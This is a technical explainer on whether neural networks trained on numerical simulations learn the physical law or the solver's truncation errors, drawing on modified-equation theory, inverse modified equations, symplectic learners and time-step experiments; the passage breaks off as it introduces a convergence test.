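# Whether neural networks trained on simulations learn the physics or the numerical solver

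## What a simulation contains besides the physics

A numerical simulation computes an approximate solution, step by step, to the equations that describe a physical system. Engineers use simulations to estimate the drag on a car body, and weather services use them to produce forecasts. The programs are slow, and an automated design search may need thousands of runs. Many research groups therefore train a neural network, called a surrogate, on a simulation program's output and use it in place of the program to predict the next state. Köhler (2026) points out in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* that another program generates the surrogate's training examples, whereas most machine learning uses photographs or texts collected from the world.

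A simulation program solves the physical equations only approximately, and its errors follow regular patterns that a neural network can also learn. Good predictions on simulated data therefore do not establish that the network has learned the physics, though researchers often say it has. A surrogate that has learned the program's errors will be wrong where the program is wrong, and a scientist who derives an equation from the network may get the wrong equation.

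### Laws, solvers and schemes

A differential equation relates a quantity to its own rate of change. For a frictionless spring, in convenient units, the equations are x' = v and v' = −x, where x is position, v is velocity, and the prime means rate of change in time. A partial differential equation also involves rates of change in space. The simplest one for a travelling wave is the advection equation, u_t + c u_x = 0, where u_t is the rate of change of u at a fixed place and u_x is the slope of u at a fixed moment. Its solutions keep their initial shape and move at speed c. Below, "law" means the differential equation that a simulation program is supposed to solve.

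A computer holds a finite list of numbers, so the program replaces the continuous line with a grid of points a distance Δx apart, continuous time with steps, and each derivative with a difference between neighbouring values. The rule for computing these differences is called the scheme, and the whole program is called the solver. The same law can have many solvers, because changing the scheme, the grid or the time step gives a different solver with different errors.

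The oldest scheme in time is forward Euler. To solve y' = f(y) it takes the slope at the start of a step of length h and follows it in a straight line to the end: the new y is the old y plus h f(y). A Taylor series shows what this leaves out:

(y(t + h) − y(t)) / h = y' + (h/2) y'' + (h²/6) y''' + …

Forward Euler treats the left side as if it were y' alone. The remaining terms are the truncation error. The largest is proportional to h, so the scheme is first-order accurate, meaning that halving the step roughly halves the error. LibreTexts' *Forward Euler method* checks this on the equation for exponential growth, where the error plotted against the step on logarithmic axes falls on a line of slope one. With a second-order scheme, halving the step reduces the error to about a quarter. Smaller steps take more computing time, so people stop reducing the step once the error is acceptable.

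### Forward Euler on a spring

For the spring, one step of forward Euler reads

x_new = x + h v,  v_new = v − h x.

Under the law, the energy E = (x² + v²)/2 never changes. When the two lines above are squared and added, the cross terms 2hxv cancel, leaving E_new = (1 + h²) E. With h = 0.1, the energy grows by one percent at every step and 2.7-fold in 100 steps, or about one and a half swings. A smaller step slows the growth but doesn't stop it. In *Harmonic motion*, Krauss and Maitre simulated a pendulum with steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 seconds and noted that the drift appears at any step size if the simulation runs long enough.

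These errors are so orderly that they amount to a different piece of physics. A Utrecht University course chapter, *Backward Error Analysis*, asks which differential equation the computed points do obey. For forward Euler the answer, to the first correction, is y' = f − (h/2) f'f, where f' is the matrix of derivatives of f. Applied to the spring, this gives

x' = v + (h/2) x,  v' = −x + (h/2) v.

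Such an equation, which a scheme's output follows more closely than it follows the physical law, is called a modified equation. Here it predicts that the energy grows like e^(ht), or by a factor of 2.718 over the 100 steps. The factor in the actual computation is 2.705. Eliminating v gives x'' = h x' − (1 + h²/4) x, which describes a spring with negative friction that pushes the mass harder the faster it moves. Real springs don't do this, but an analyst who fitted an equation to the computed points would find the friction term, and theorists have worked out when a neural network does too.

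The solver's error can change the kind of motion as well as its size. The Utrecht chapter starts a pendulum at rest, 135 degrees from its lowest point, and computes 200 steps of size h = 0.1. Under the exact law, the pendulum would swing back and forth forever. Under forward Euler, it gains energy until it goes over the top and begins to rotate. Under backward Euler, which uses the slope at the end of each step, it loses energy and winds down towards rest. A third scheme, symplectic Euler, updates the angle q first and uses the new angle to update the velocity p. Its pendulum keeps swinging on what looks like a closed orbit, and its first modified equation exactly conserves the true energy plus (h/2) p sin q. A conserved quantity found in simulated data may therefore come from the scheme rather than the physics.

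The first correction is the first term in a series in powers of the step size h. For most equations the series diverges, so analysts truncate it. At the best stopping point, the remaining mismatch over one step is exponentially small in 1/h, far below the scheme's own error.

### Three different time steps

The h above is the length of one solver step. Data files often leave out most of these steps, so the saving interval, the time between one stored state and the next, can be many solver steps long. In one experiment in *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, Patel (2026) trained networks to jump across fifteen solver steps at once on Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of a fluid with steepening fronts.

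Suppose a programmer runs forward Euler on the spring with h = 0.1 and stores every state, then runs it again with h = 0.01 and stores every tenth state. Both files hold states 0.1 time units apart, but the energy grows by 1 percent between consecutive states in the first file and by 0.1 percent in the second. If networks trained on the two files reproduce these growth rates, they have learned something from the solver, because the two runs differ only in step size.

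The third step is the one the trained model takes. In some models the network supplies only the right-hand side f, and a built-in scheme integrates f to make predictions, using its own steps, called learner steps. This scheme also has a truncation error. If the scheme is coarse and the data are accurate, training has to distort f to compensate, and the distorted equation is called the inverse modified equation. A surrogate that maps one stored state directly to the next has no inner scheme, so its step is the saving interval.

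Experiments that "change the time step" may change the solver's step, the learner's step, or the interval between saved states. Changing the solver's step changes the errors in the data. Changing the learner's step changes what the network must do to fit the data, but not the data themselves. A longer saving interval means the network must learn to predict further ahead at once, even when the solver's run is the same.

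### Upwind differences on a travelling wave

Errors in space behave in much the same way. First-order upwind is a scheme for the advection equation that takes forward Euler in time and, for the slope in space, the difference between a grid point and its neighbour on the side the wave comes from. Write σ = c Δt/Δx for the fraction of a cell that the wave crosses in one solver step Δt. Then

u_new at a point = (1 − σ) × (old u there) + σ × (old u at the upwind neighbour).

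With σ = 1/2, the new value is the average of the two. The law would move the profile half a cell without changing its shape. Averaging also moves it half a cell, but flattens it, because each peak is averaged with a lower value and each trough with a higher one.

Bodnár, Fraunié and Kozel (2021), in *Modified equation for a class of explicit and implicit schemes*, work out how much. The Taylor series for the difference in time leaves an error −(Δt/2) u_tt on the right-hand side, and the one for the difference in space leaves +(c Δx/2) u_xx. The law itself implies u_tt = c² u_xx, so the two errors combine:

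u_t + c u_x = (c Δx/2)(1 − σ) u_xx.

The right-hand side is a diffusion term, which the law does not have. It is the same term that describes heat spreading along a rod. The upwind scheme approximates the law to first order and this modified equation to second order. For c = 1, a domain of length 1 with 64 cells, and σ = 1/2, the diffusion coefficient is 1/256, or about 0.0039.

Because of the factor (1 − σ), a smaller solver time step can produce data further from the law. The two errors have opposite signs and cancel at σ = 1, where the scheme just copies each value one cell along. Reducing the time step on the same grid lowers σ and so strengthens the diffusion, up to 0.0078 in this example.

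Numerical dissipation is damping that comes from the scheme and is absent from the law. Numerical dispersion is an error in wave speed, usually larger for short waves than for long ones. The upwind scheme has no speed error at σ = 1/2, but the Crank–Nicolson scheme does. It takes the slope from the neighbours on both sides and averages it over the old and new times. Bodnár and colleagues list its modified equation, which has the term −(2 + σ²)(c Δx²/12) u_xxx on the right. This third derivative changes the speed of each wave but not its height, so a sharp front, which is a sum of many waves, breaks up into ripples.

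At every step, each scheme multiplies a wave of a given length by a factor (its Fourier symbol) that can be calculated exactly. The table shows the result for waves that travel once around a periodic domain, where whatever leaves on the right re-enters on the left, with the same 64 cells and σ = 1/2.

| Crests in the domain | Height left under the law | Height left under upwind | Speed under Crank–Nicolson, relative to the law |
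|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 86% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 8% | 97% |
| 8 | 100% | 0.004% | 89% |

Numerical analysts have argued about how literally to take modified equations. Warming and Hyett (1974), in *The modified equation approach to the stability and accuracy analysis*, described the modified equation as the one a program actually solves, apart from rounding. *A critical analysis of the modified equation technique of Warming and Hyett* (1990) objected that the full equation has infinitely many terms and no settled boundary conditions, so it lacks a proper mathematical definition. Despite this objection, the technique still works as a way of expanding the logarithm of the factor that multiplies each wave. *Stability theory for some scalar finite difference schemes* also reports considerable scepticism, mostly about missing theoretical justification. The dispute has little effect on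 the two wave examples, because the figures in the table come directly from the schemes. For a nonlinear flow between walls, a modified equation is better treated as a guide to the leading error.

### What else the code puts into the data

Truncation error is the best understood addition, but there are others. Many solvers use implicit schemes, such as Crank–Nicolson, which define the new state through an equation that the program must then solve. Large programs usually do this by repeatedly improving a guess until the remaining mismatch falls below a tolerance. Köhler gives one part in 100,000 as typical for single-precision arithmetic. The solution is therefore approximate, which adds another error. In *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training*, Setinek, Paischer and colleagues (2026) distinguish this error, which shrinks exponentially with the number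 of iterations, from grid error, which shrinks only as a power of the resolution.

Networks can learn the error left by stopping a solver early. Setinek and colleagues trained a surrogate on simulations of a deforming elastic solid that had stopped after different numbers of iterations, with an input indicating how far each had got. When they varied that input after training, the surrogate's error closely followed the simulator's, until it levelled off near the most accurate settings at the limit of what the network could fit.

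Subgrid models are harder to classify. Air flowing over a wing contains eddies much smaller than any practical grid cell, so the code includes a formula for their average effect. Setinek and colleagues count such turbulence formulas as modelling error, along with the choice of equations and boundary conditions. More iterations won't remove this error, and a finer grid won't necessarily remove it either. If the formula counts as part of the physical law, a network can learn that law perfectly and still predict the real airflow incorrectly.

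Training data also depends on which simulations people choose to run. They pick the starting states, usually by drawing them at random from a family of profiles, and may discard the first part of each run so that only a settled regime remains. They also choose the boundary conditions, and a training set made only of periodic domains contains no example of a wall. Starting states also affect the numerical error. Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller (2024), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, note that each truncation term is a power of the grid spacing multiplied by a derivative of the solution, so a steep starting profile brings a larger error than a gentle one on the same grid. In the table above, the same solver takes 14 percent off a wave with one crest and 92 percent off a wave with four.

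Finally, the people who train the network may add small random disturbances, or noise, to the training inputs. This noise comes from neither the law nor the solver. It helps prepare the network for long predictions, or rollouts, in which each output becomes the next input and small mistakes soon produce states unlike any in the training data.

### Three things a network may have learned

A network that predicts simulated data well may have learned the physical law, or it may have learned the solver's approximation to that law, including the numerical scheme's dissipation or dispersion. It may instead have learned regularities that hold only for the starting states and boundaries in the training runs.

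The upwind example can show which of these a network has learned. Suppose a network is trained on output from the solver with 64 cells and σ = 1/2, using only waves with a single crest, of various heights and positions. At every step the solver moves such a wave half a cell and reduces its height by 0.12 percent. The trained network is then given a wave with four crests and run for 128 steps, long enough for the wave to travel once around the domain. If the network has learned the law, the wave returns at full height. If it has learned the solver's approximation, the wave returns at 8 percent of its original height. A crude rule that moves any profile half a cell and shrinks it by 0.12 percent also fits every training example exactly. If the network has learned that rule, the four-crest wave returns at 86 percent.

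On single-crest waves, the crude rule and the solver agree completely, and the law differs from both by 0.12 percent per step, which is less than the prediction error of many networks. More test data of the same kind would therefore do little to show which of the three a network has learned. Data with four crests would reveal whether a network had learned the crude rule, but if the data came from the same solver, a network that had learned the law would be marked wrong.

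That last problem affects much of the published evidence. Patel observes that surrogates are usually tested against fresh runs of the solver that trained them, so a surrogate that copies the solver's errors scores as well as one that learns the law, or better. Köhler makes the same complaint about fixed public datasets such as PDEBench, a collection of simulated flows and waves, because users cannot replace the solver behind the data with a better one and so cannot tell whether a surrogate merely reproduces that solver's errors. Scoring both the solver and the surrogate against a reference solution that is exact, or much more accurate than either, removes this ambiguity. It can also reveal that a surrogate is closer to the law than its training data, which the usual test would miss.

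Researchers have used several methods to distinguish between the three possibilities. Some prove theorems about which equation a network must recover when it is trained only on computed trajectories. Others regenerate the training data with one thing changed, such as the solver step, the scheme or the range of starting states, and check whether the network's behaviour changes too. Others test the network against a second simulation code and against laboratory or observational measurements. A smaller body of work examines the inside of the trained network and compares its update rule with known schemes.

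## Theory: which equation a network recovers from computed trajectories

Even if a model reproduces every stored state of a simulation, the differential equation it has learned may differ from the physical law. Which equation it learns depends on the numerical scheme that produced the data and on the scheme built into the model, if it has one. For smooth problems and small steps, mathematicians can derive this equation before training.

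### Backward error analysis

Backward error analysis is the general method for finding a scheme's modified equation. The standard treatment is by Hairer, Wanner and Lubich (2002), in *Backward Error Analysis and Structure Preservation*, a chapter of their textbook on numerical integration. A shorter account by Hairer, in *Challenges in Geometric Numerical Integration*, gives the recipe. Write the unknown equation as a series in the step h,

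y' = f + h f₂ + h² f₃ + …,

insert its solution into the scheme, and compare powers of h. One step of forward Euler lands on y + h f. The unknown equation, solved exactly for a time h, leads to y + h f + h² (f₂ + ½ f'f) + …. These agree to second order only if f₂ = −½ f'f, which is the correction that gave the spring its negative friction. Each further power of h fixes one more function.

If the series stops after N terms, the mismatch over one step is proportional to h^(N+1). At the best stopping point, where N is proportional to 1/h, Hairer bounds the mismatch by a constant times h e^(−γ/(ωh)), where γ depends on the scheme and ω is related to the highest frequency in the solution. The theory therefore applies only when the step is short compared with the fastest oscillation. In that case, a flexible network fitted to the solver's output has a definite target, the modified equation. For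 a particle in a double-well potential, Hairer found that even a few terms of this equation closely follow forward Euler's outward spiral with a step as large as 0.3.

### The inverse modified equation

A model with a built-in integrator, called a learner below, distorts its equation to compensate for the integrator's error. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2020) worked out the form of this distortion in *Inverse modified differential equations for discovery of dynamics*, using a construction from numerical analysis. Chartier, Hairer and Vilmart had used it in *Numerical integrators based on modified differential equations* to alter an equation so that a simple scheme would solve the original more accurately. Zhu and colleagues observed that training makes the same alteration automatically.

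The construction starts from another series, f_h = f + h f₁ + h² f₂ + …, and requires one step of the learner's scheme, applied to f_h, to land where the exact solution of the law lands. For forward Euler the condition is

y + h f_h(y) = y + h f + (h²/2) f'f + (h³/6) (f''(f,f) + f'f'f) + …,

so f_h = f + (h/2) f'f + …. The first correction has the opposite sign from the one in the modified equation. There is also a simple interpretation: an Euler learner finds the average velocity over the whole step, whereas the law gives the velocity at its start.

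For a scheme of order p, the first p − 1 corrections are zero, and the next is minus the leading coefficient of the scheme's one-step error. If we truncate the series after the h^K term and apply the scheme to it, the result matches the true flow over one step with an error of order h^(K+2). For Euler's method with K = 0, the truncated series is the law itself, and the one-step error is of order h².

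A learner may take several steps between stored states. Zhu and colleagues proved that the same series still applies, with h as the learner step, so the distortion depends on the learner step and not on the saving interval. In an experiment on a damped oscillator with cubic forces, they trained Euler learners with a step of 0.005 on accurate data saved every 0.01 and every 0.04 time units. The learned equation's distance from the law, integrated over the region of the data, was 0.139 both times. With a learner step of 0.04, that distance rose to 1.056, but the learned equation was only 0.037 from the inverse modified equation truncated at h³.

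They also proved a pair of bounds for Runge–Kutta schemes, the family that includes forward Euler. Let T be the saving interval, and let L be the largest prediction error over a neighbourhood of the point in question, divided by T. Then

distance from the truncated inverse modified equation ≤ c₁ e^(−γ/T^(1/q)) + C L,

distance from the law ≤ c₂ h^p + C L.

The constants depend on the scheme and on how smooth the functions are. The theorem assumes noise-free states and a sufficiently small T. It also assumes that the law and the trained network are both analytic, meaning that each equals its Taylor series near every point, and that both stay below a common bound on complex inputs. The prediction error must also be small on those inputs, which nobody can check from data. Networks built from the popular ReLU function are not analytic because ReLU has a corner at zero.

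Later, Zhu, Wu and Tang (2022), in *Error analysis based on inverse modified differential equations for discovery of dynamics*, removed the complex inputs from the loss. Their result covers linear multistep methods, which combine several consecutive states in one formula:

Σ α_m y_(n+m) = h Σ β_m f(y_(n+m)).

Substituting the stored states into this formula turns training into ordinary regression for f. Let L now be the squared mismatch in the formula, integrated over a neighbourhood of the region of interest. The learned equation's integrated distance from the truncated inverse modified equation is then at most c₁ e^(−γ/h^(2/5)) + c₀ √L, and its distance from the law is at most c₂ h^p + c₀ √L. A further theorem replaces L with terms that shrink as the network widens and the sample grows, but the h^p term remains.

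*An Error Analysis Framework for Neural Network Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (Terakawa, Matsubara and Yaguchi, 2021) uses a more elementary method that gives exact answers without a series. It studies x' = λx, where the real part of the complex number λ is a growth rate and the imaginary part is a frequency. A learner that fits perfect data finds x' = αx instead, and the relative error |α − λ|/|λ| depends only on the product hλ. For forward Euler, α = (e^(hλ) − 1)/h. For the explicit midpoint rule, which takes its slope from a trial half-step, α contains the square root of 2e^(hλ) − 1. If the quantity decays by more than half in one step, 2e^(hλ) − 1 is negative, so no real decay rate fits.

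They tested the prediction on the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta scheme with λ = 1.5i and h = 1, a rather coarse step. The trained network oscillated at about the right frequency, but its amplitude grew, as predicted. Terakawa and colleagues note that such errors don't matter if users always run the model with the scheme and step it was trained with. The errors become a problem when someone wants the equation itself, for instance to insert it into a larger model or solve it with a program that chooses its own steps.

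### The spring with a step of 0.1

These theorems assume that the data follow the law exactly. If the data come from a solver, the same argument applies with the solver's modified equation in place of the law. The solver distorts the law, and the learner's scheme then distorts the result in the opposite direction. For the frictionless spring, both distortions have a closed form.

The spring's law is y' = A y, where y holds position and velocity and the matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The motion has growth rate 0 and frequency 1. Over a time h, the exact motion multiplies y by e^(hA), a rotation through h radians, while forward Euler multiplies it by I + hA, where I is the identity matrix. B denotes the matrix that the learner finds.

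With accurate data and an Euler learner, a perfect fit requires I + hB = e^(hA), so B = (e^(hA) − I)/h. For h = 0.1 this gives a growth rate of −0.04996, which is spurious damping, and a frequency of 0.99833. The damping appears because the true motion follows a circle and an Euler step along the tangent would land outside it, so the learned velocity has to point slightly inward. Forward Euler with a step of 0.1 reproduces the data perfectly, but an accurate integrator applied to the learned equation loses 27 percent of the amplitude in every oscillation.

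When the data come from Euler's method and the learner is accurate, B must satisfy e^(hB) = I + hA, so B = log(I + hA)/h. The growth rate is then +0.04975 and the frequency is 0.99669. This is the earlier spring with negative friction, but with every term of its modified equation included.

When the solver and the learner both use Euler's method with the same step h, the condition is I + hB = I + hA, so B = A. The learner recovers the law exactly because its error cancels the solver's.

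| Training data | Learner's scheme | Learned growth rate | Learned frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact states | Forward Euler, step 0.1 | −0.04996 | 0.99833 |
| Forward Euler, step 0.1 | Accurate | +0.04975 | 0.99669 |
| Forward Euler, step 0.1 | Forward Euler, step 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forward Euler, step 0.01, every tenth state saved | Forward Euler, step 0.1 | −0.04498 | 0.99880 |
| Exact states | Explicit midpoint, step 0.1 | −0.00012 | 0.99835 |
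| Exact states | Two-step Adams–Bashforth, step 0.1 | −0.00025 | 0.99586 |

The cancellation would fail on measured data because a real spring doesn't move in Euler steps. States recorded from it every 0.1 time units follow e^(hA), so the same learner would find damping of 0.04996 in a spring that has none. Testing the method first on Euler data with the same step wouldn't reveal this error, because recovery there would be perfect. If the real spring had friction, the spurious damping would add to it.

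The cancellation can also largely disappear within simulation. The fourth row of the table uses the same law, learner and saving interval as the third, but the solver takes steps of 0.01. The data are more accurate, yet the learned equation is worse because nine tenths of the spurious damping returns. The same kind of cancellation can occur in partial differential equations when the solver and the learner share a scheme.

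### Energy-conserving systems

The equations of motion for a system without friction follow from its Hamiltonian, H, which is the energy written in terms of position q and momentum p. They are q' = ∂H/∂p and p' = −∂H/∂q. Symplectic schemes preserve a geometric property of this motion, which for a single mass on a spring is area in the plane of q and p. When a symplectic scheme solves Hamiltonian equations, its modified equation also has a Hamiltonian, the modified Hamiltonian. The scheme almost conserves this function, so the true energy oscillates without drifting. According to Hairer, the energy error of a scheme of order r stays of order h^r over times that grow exponentially with 1/h.

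Symplectic Euler, with the momentum updated first, treats the spring as follows:

p_new = p − h q,  q_new = q + h p_new.

Substituting the updated p and q into p² + q² − h p q gives exactly the same value as before the step, for every h. The computed points therefore lie on an ellipse tilted at 45 degrees, whereas the physical law gives a circle. With h = 0.1, the ellipse is 5 percent longer than it is wide, and the true energy p²/2 + q²/2 rises and falls by about 10 percent during each turn. A network trained to find a quantity that stays constant along these trajectories will find p² + q² − h p q rather than the energy, which varies in the data and would give a higher loss.

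A Hamiltonian neural network outputs a single number, the energy, and computes the motion from the energy's derivatives. It conserves its learned energy by construction, but the training scheme still affects what it learns. David and Méhats (2023), in *Symplectic learning for Hamiltonian neural networks*, proved that with exact snapshots and a forward Euler loss, no energy function can fit the data perfectly. For the spring, a perfect fit needs damping of 0.04996, which no energy function can produce. If the data fill a disc evenly, the best fit keeps the rotation and omits the damping. It gives the right circles at 0.998 of the right speed and leaves an error that training cannot remove.

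In their experiments on a spring, a pendulum and a double pendulum, with snapshots between 0.05 and 0.8 time units apart, the forward Euler losses soon levelled off at values proportional to h². Zhu and colleagues had seen the same plateau on a pendulum with snapshots 0.1 apart, where the loss stopped at about 8 × 10⁻⁶ for a forward Euler network, compared with 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a symplectic Euler network. They also trained each type on two different regions of the pendulum's states. The symplectic networks recovered the same equation from both regions, but the forward Euler networks recovered two different ones, so what they learned depended partly on the choice of training states.

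With a symplectic learner, an energy function that fits accurate data perfectly exists, at least locally and for small enough steps. Offen and Ober-Blöbaum (2021) call it the inverse modified Hamiltonian in *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems*. Its first correction is (h/2) H_q·H_p for symplectic Euler, where the subscripts denote derivatives, and is proportional to h² for the implicit midpoint rule, which evaluates the slope halfway between the two endpoints. Hu, Martín de Diego and colleagues (2026) give exact formulas for the spring in *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods*. With h = 0.1, the symplectic Euler learner learns 1.0033 H + 0.0502 qp, whose level curves are ellipses tilted the opposite way from those in symplectic Euler data. The midpoint learner learns 1.0008 H, which gives the correct circles but motion that is 0.08 percent too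 fast.

Offen and Ober-Blöbaum made use of this distortion. They fitted the inverse modified Hamiltonian with Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions, and made predictions with the same symplectic scheme and step size, so that the errors cancelled. On a pendulum with a step of 0.3 and 700 training points, the learned function kept the energy error within about 4 × 10⁻⁷. For comparison, they also ran the true law through the same scheme. With the true law, symplectic Euler would have needed steps 10,000 times smaller to do as well.

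The next test used the Hénon–Heiles system, a model of a star's orbit in a galaxy, with the star starting just below the energy it needs to escape. With symplectic Euler and a step of 0.1, the simulated star wrongly escaped by about time 1,200 under the true law but stayed bound until at least time 40,000 under the learned function. The learned function therefore gave better predictions on this test, even though it was further from the true law. A Gaussian process fitted directly to the map from one state to the next, without an energy function, produced a star that slowly lost energy and settled at the centre. Neither the true law nor the high-precision solver that generated the data has this damping.

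Applying the modified-equation formula to the learned function after training undoes the distortion and gives the physical energy. For symplectic Euler, the corrected energy is the learned one minus (h/2) times the product of its q and p derivatives, plus smaller terms. Offen and Ober-Blöbaum recovered the pendulum's energy this way, with a typical error of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ from 160 training points. David and Méhats derived the same correction by another method and found that it reduced the error from order h to order h². With snapshots 0.8 apart, the correction overshot and left an ellipse tilted the other way. *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026) recommends a similar correction after training with the midpoint rule.

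Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Symplectic Recurrent Neural Networks*, were more concerned with prediction. They trained Hamiltonian networks over several consecutive steps and used leapfrog, a symplectic scheme, in both training and testing. They report that these models were far more robust than the alternatives when the energy function was complicated or the data noisy. David and Méhats point out that Chen and colleagues did not correct the learned energy afterwards. The networks could therefore have predicted well while having learned leapfrog's inverse modified Hamiltonian rather than the physical one.

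Some networks have no separate integrator because each layer is a small symplectic step. *Symplectic Neural Networks Based on Dynamical Systems* (2024) extends the analysis to these networks by defining the inverse modified Hamiltonian as the sum of the layers' energy functions.

Hu and colleagues divide the error in a learned energy into parts due to finite sampling, the limits of the fitting method and the learner's scheme. More trajectories do not reduce the distortion from the scheme, but combining several fits can. The learner is fitted to the same accurate trajectories using states one interval apart, then two, and so on, and the results are added with suitable weights. For the spring and the midpoint rule, intervals of 0.1 and 0.2 give 1.00083 H and 1.00335 H. Four thirds of the first minus one third of the second is 0.999997 H.

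### Identifying the law from simulated data

Combining intervals works because the trajectories are exact. If a solver had computed them, combining estimates from different intervals between training states would remove the learner's error but not the solver's. With symplectic Euler data, for example, the combined estimates would approach the tilted ellipse.

Data from one scheme at one step size determine only a map from each state to the next. Many equations are consistent with that map, because each possible scheme has its own equation that reproduces it. In the Euler file for the spring, the map is I + 0.1A. If the states came from Euler steps, the equation is a frictionless spring. If they are exact snapshots, the equation has a growth rate of 0.04975. If they came from backward Euler steps, the growth rate is 0.099. All three fit every state in the file with zero error, so more runs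 of the same solver or a larger network would not show which is correct. The same ambiguity remains when someone extracts an equation from a surrogate that maps states directly to later states.

Some equations that fit the data exactly are very different from the true one. A spring with frequency 1 and a spring with frequency 63.8 look identical in snapshots taken every 0.1 time units, because the faster one completes exactly one extra turn between snapshots. Terakawa and colleagues found that, with the explicit midpoint rule, two values of λ always fit data from x' = λx exactly. For the spring, the unwanted value gives motion that decays at a rate of 20 and turns backwards. Zhu, Wu and Tang give an example in which the true law is steady motion at velocity −1. With the two-step Adams–Bashforth formula and time step h, adding a term proportional to e^(x ln 3/h) to this law does not change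 the fit, however large its coefficient.

Requiring smoothness rules out most of these cases, since the spurious terms vary rapidly when h is small. Zhu, Wu and Tang assume smoothness in their theorems. They expect ordinary training to satisfy this assumption because gradient descent tends to fit slowly varying functions first, but this remains a conjecture supported by experiments. Smoothness cannot distinguish the law from its modified equation, because both are smooth.

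Comparing data from two solver step sizes can distinguish solver error from real negative friction. An accurate learner finds a growth rate of 0.04975 in Euler data with a step of 0.1 and 0.02497 with a step of 0.05. Growth caused by real negative friction would not halve with the step. Linear extrapolation to a step of zero gives a growth rate of 0.0002, close to the law's value.

Training on data from a second scheme also helps. From backward Euler data with a step of 0.1, an accurate learner recovers a growth rate of −0.04975, the exact opposite of the forward Euler result, which shows that the friction is numerical. But the learned frequency is 0.99669 for both schemes, which is slightly too low, so agreement between two schemes doesn't prove that a learned value is correct.

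The remaining option is to know something about the law in advance. If we know that the system conserves energy, we can rule out the growing spring. If we know that the energy is a function of momentum plus a function of position, we can rule out the term −h p q in the tilted ellipse. But a scheme's error may fit the assumed form. Data from the implicit midpoint rule with a step of 0.1 conserve the spring's true energy exactly, and an accurate learner finds a frictionless spring with frequency 0.99917. Energy conservation alone gives no reason to reject this result, but also knowing that x' must equal v does, because the learned equation has x' = 0.99917 v.

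### Where the theory stops

Some schemes have exact inverse modified equations, not just truncated series, but only for small enough steps. Hu and colleagues show that the spring's inverse modified Hamiltonian becomes infinite when the learner's step reaches a quarter of a period for symplectic Euler, or half a period for the midpoint rule.

Many working simulations also lie outside the small-step range. Hairer simulated 100 particles that attract and repel one another like atoms, using a time step so large that the step multiplied by the highest frequency was about 1. The energy stayed nearly constant, and Hairer says this has not been explained. Fluid simulations have the same difficulty because their grids carry very short waves. In the upwind example with σ = 1/2, the time step multiplied by the frequency is about 1.6 for the shortest wave on the grid. That equation is linear, so its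 Fourier symbol still gives an exact answer, but nonlinear flows have no equivalent.

The bounds also require a training loss near zero throughout a region, which real networks do not reach. Zhu and colleagues trained explicit midpoint learners on the Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three equations derived from a model of convection. With a learner step of 0.04, the learned equation was 0.116 from the truncated inverse modified equation and 0.306 from the law. With a step of 0.005, the distances were 0.0048 and 0.0079, so training error had become comparable to the effect the theory describes. Noise adds further error, which David and Méhats left out of their analysis, while Hu and colleagues bound its effect for their own fitting method.

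The theory's predictions can fail for chaotic systems even when the data are exact. For the double pendulum with snapshots 0.4 and 0.8 apart, David and Méhats found that the errors no longer followed the predicted powers of h, and they suspect that such widely spaced data miss part of the motion. In one of the Lorenz experiments, the learned model followed the inverse modified equation until about time 4. By then that equation's trajectory had moved away from the law's trajectory, which was the only one in the training data, so the network had no examples of the states it was entering. The learned model then drifted away from both trajectories.

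## Experiments that change the time step

If a trained model fits its data only because its errors cancel those of its integrator, running it with a different time step h should worsen the fit. Researchers have tested this mainly on neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), in which a network N supplies the rate of change, x' = N(x), to a built-in integrator. The integrator is often forward Euler or the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta scheme (RK4). RK4 evaluates the network four times per step and combines the four slopes, which makes its error proportional to h⁴.

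Training usually compares the output of the learner's integrator with the data and never checks the network's own output directly. After training, the user can keep the network's weights and change that integrator's time step or scheme. The data stay the same, so these experiments test for effects of the learner's integrator, not of the solver that generated the data.

### Coarse training steps

Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, ran an early version of the experiment on classification. The neural ODE transforms the input, which is its starting state, and a final layer predicts the class from the final state. They used two synthetic tasks and two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). In the first synthetic task, points lie on three concentric spheres, and the inner and outer spheres form a single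 class. In the second, a particle slides with friction through a landscape with three valleys, and the model predicts which valley it will stop in.

The researchers trained models with forward Euler or RK4 at a range of fixed steps. They then tested the Euler-trained models with Euler, the midpoint rule and RK4, at between half and twice the training step. When the test solver matched the training solver, accuracy did not clearly depend on the step size. When they switched to a better solver on the particle task, a model trained with h = 1/256 kept its accuracy, while the accuracy of one trained with h = 1/8 dropped sharply. The coarse model's computed paths also crossed, which solutions of x' = N(x) cannot do because each state determines a single path.

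For each task, Ott and colleagues found a critical step size below which accuracy no longer depends on the test solver, provided that solver is at least as accurate as the training solver. RK4 has a larger critical step than Euler because its error is smaller.

They also proposed a way to find this step during training. Every 50 training iterations, the program measures accuracy on one batch of data with the training solver and again with a more accurate one. If accuracy is clearly worse with the more accurate solver, the program shortens the step; otherwise it lengthens it slightly. The step therefore repeatedly rises to the critical value and drops back. The table compares this method, using Euler for training and midpoint for checking, with a search over fixed steps.

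| Task | Network evaluations per iteration, on either side of the critical step | Average with step adaptation | Accuracy, fixed step | Accuracy, step adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric spheres (2D) | 65–129 | 100.5 | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Particle, three valleys | 33–65 | 43.3 | 79.0% | 76.5% |
| MNIST | 9–16 | 9.8 | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17–33 | 21.9 | 54.7% | 55.0% |

More evaluations mean smaller steps, so the synthetic tasks needed finer steps than the images did. (The paper's text describes their critical steps as larger, which its own counts contradict.)

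Classification accuracy can miss a moderate distortion of N, because a predicted class changes only when the end state crosses a decision boundary. The critical step therefore depends on both the equation and how much error the final layer tolerates.

### The convergence test

In *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022) moved the experiment to physical systems and measured the error in the trajectory itself. They adapted a routine check from numerical analysis, in which programmers shrink an integrator's step and confirm that the error falls at the expected rate. Their version works as follows, where Δt is the time between saved states.

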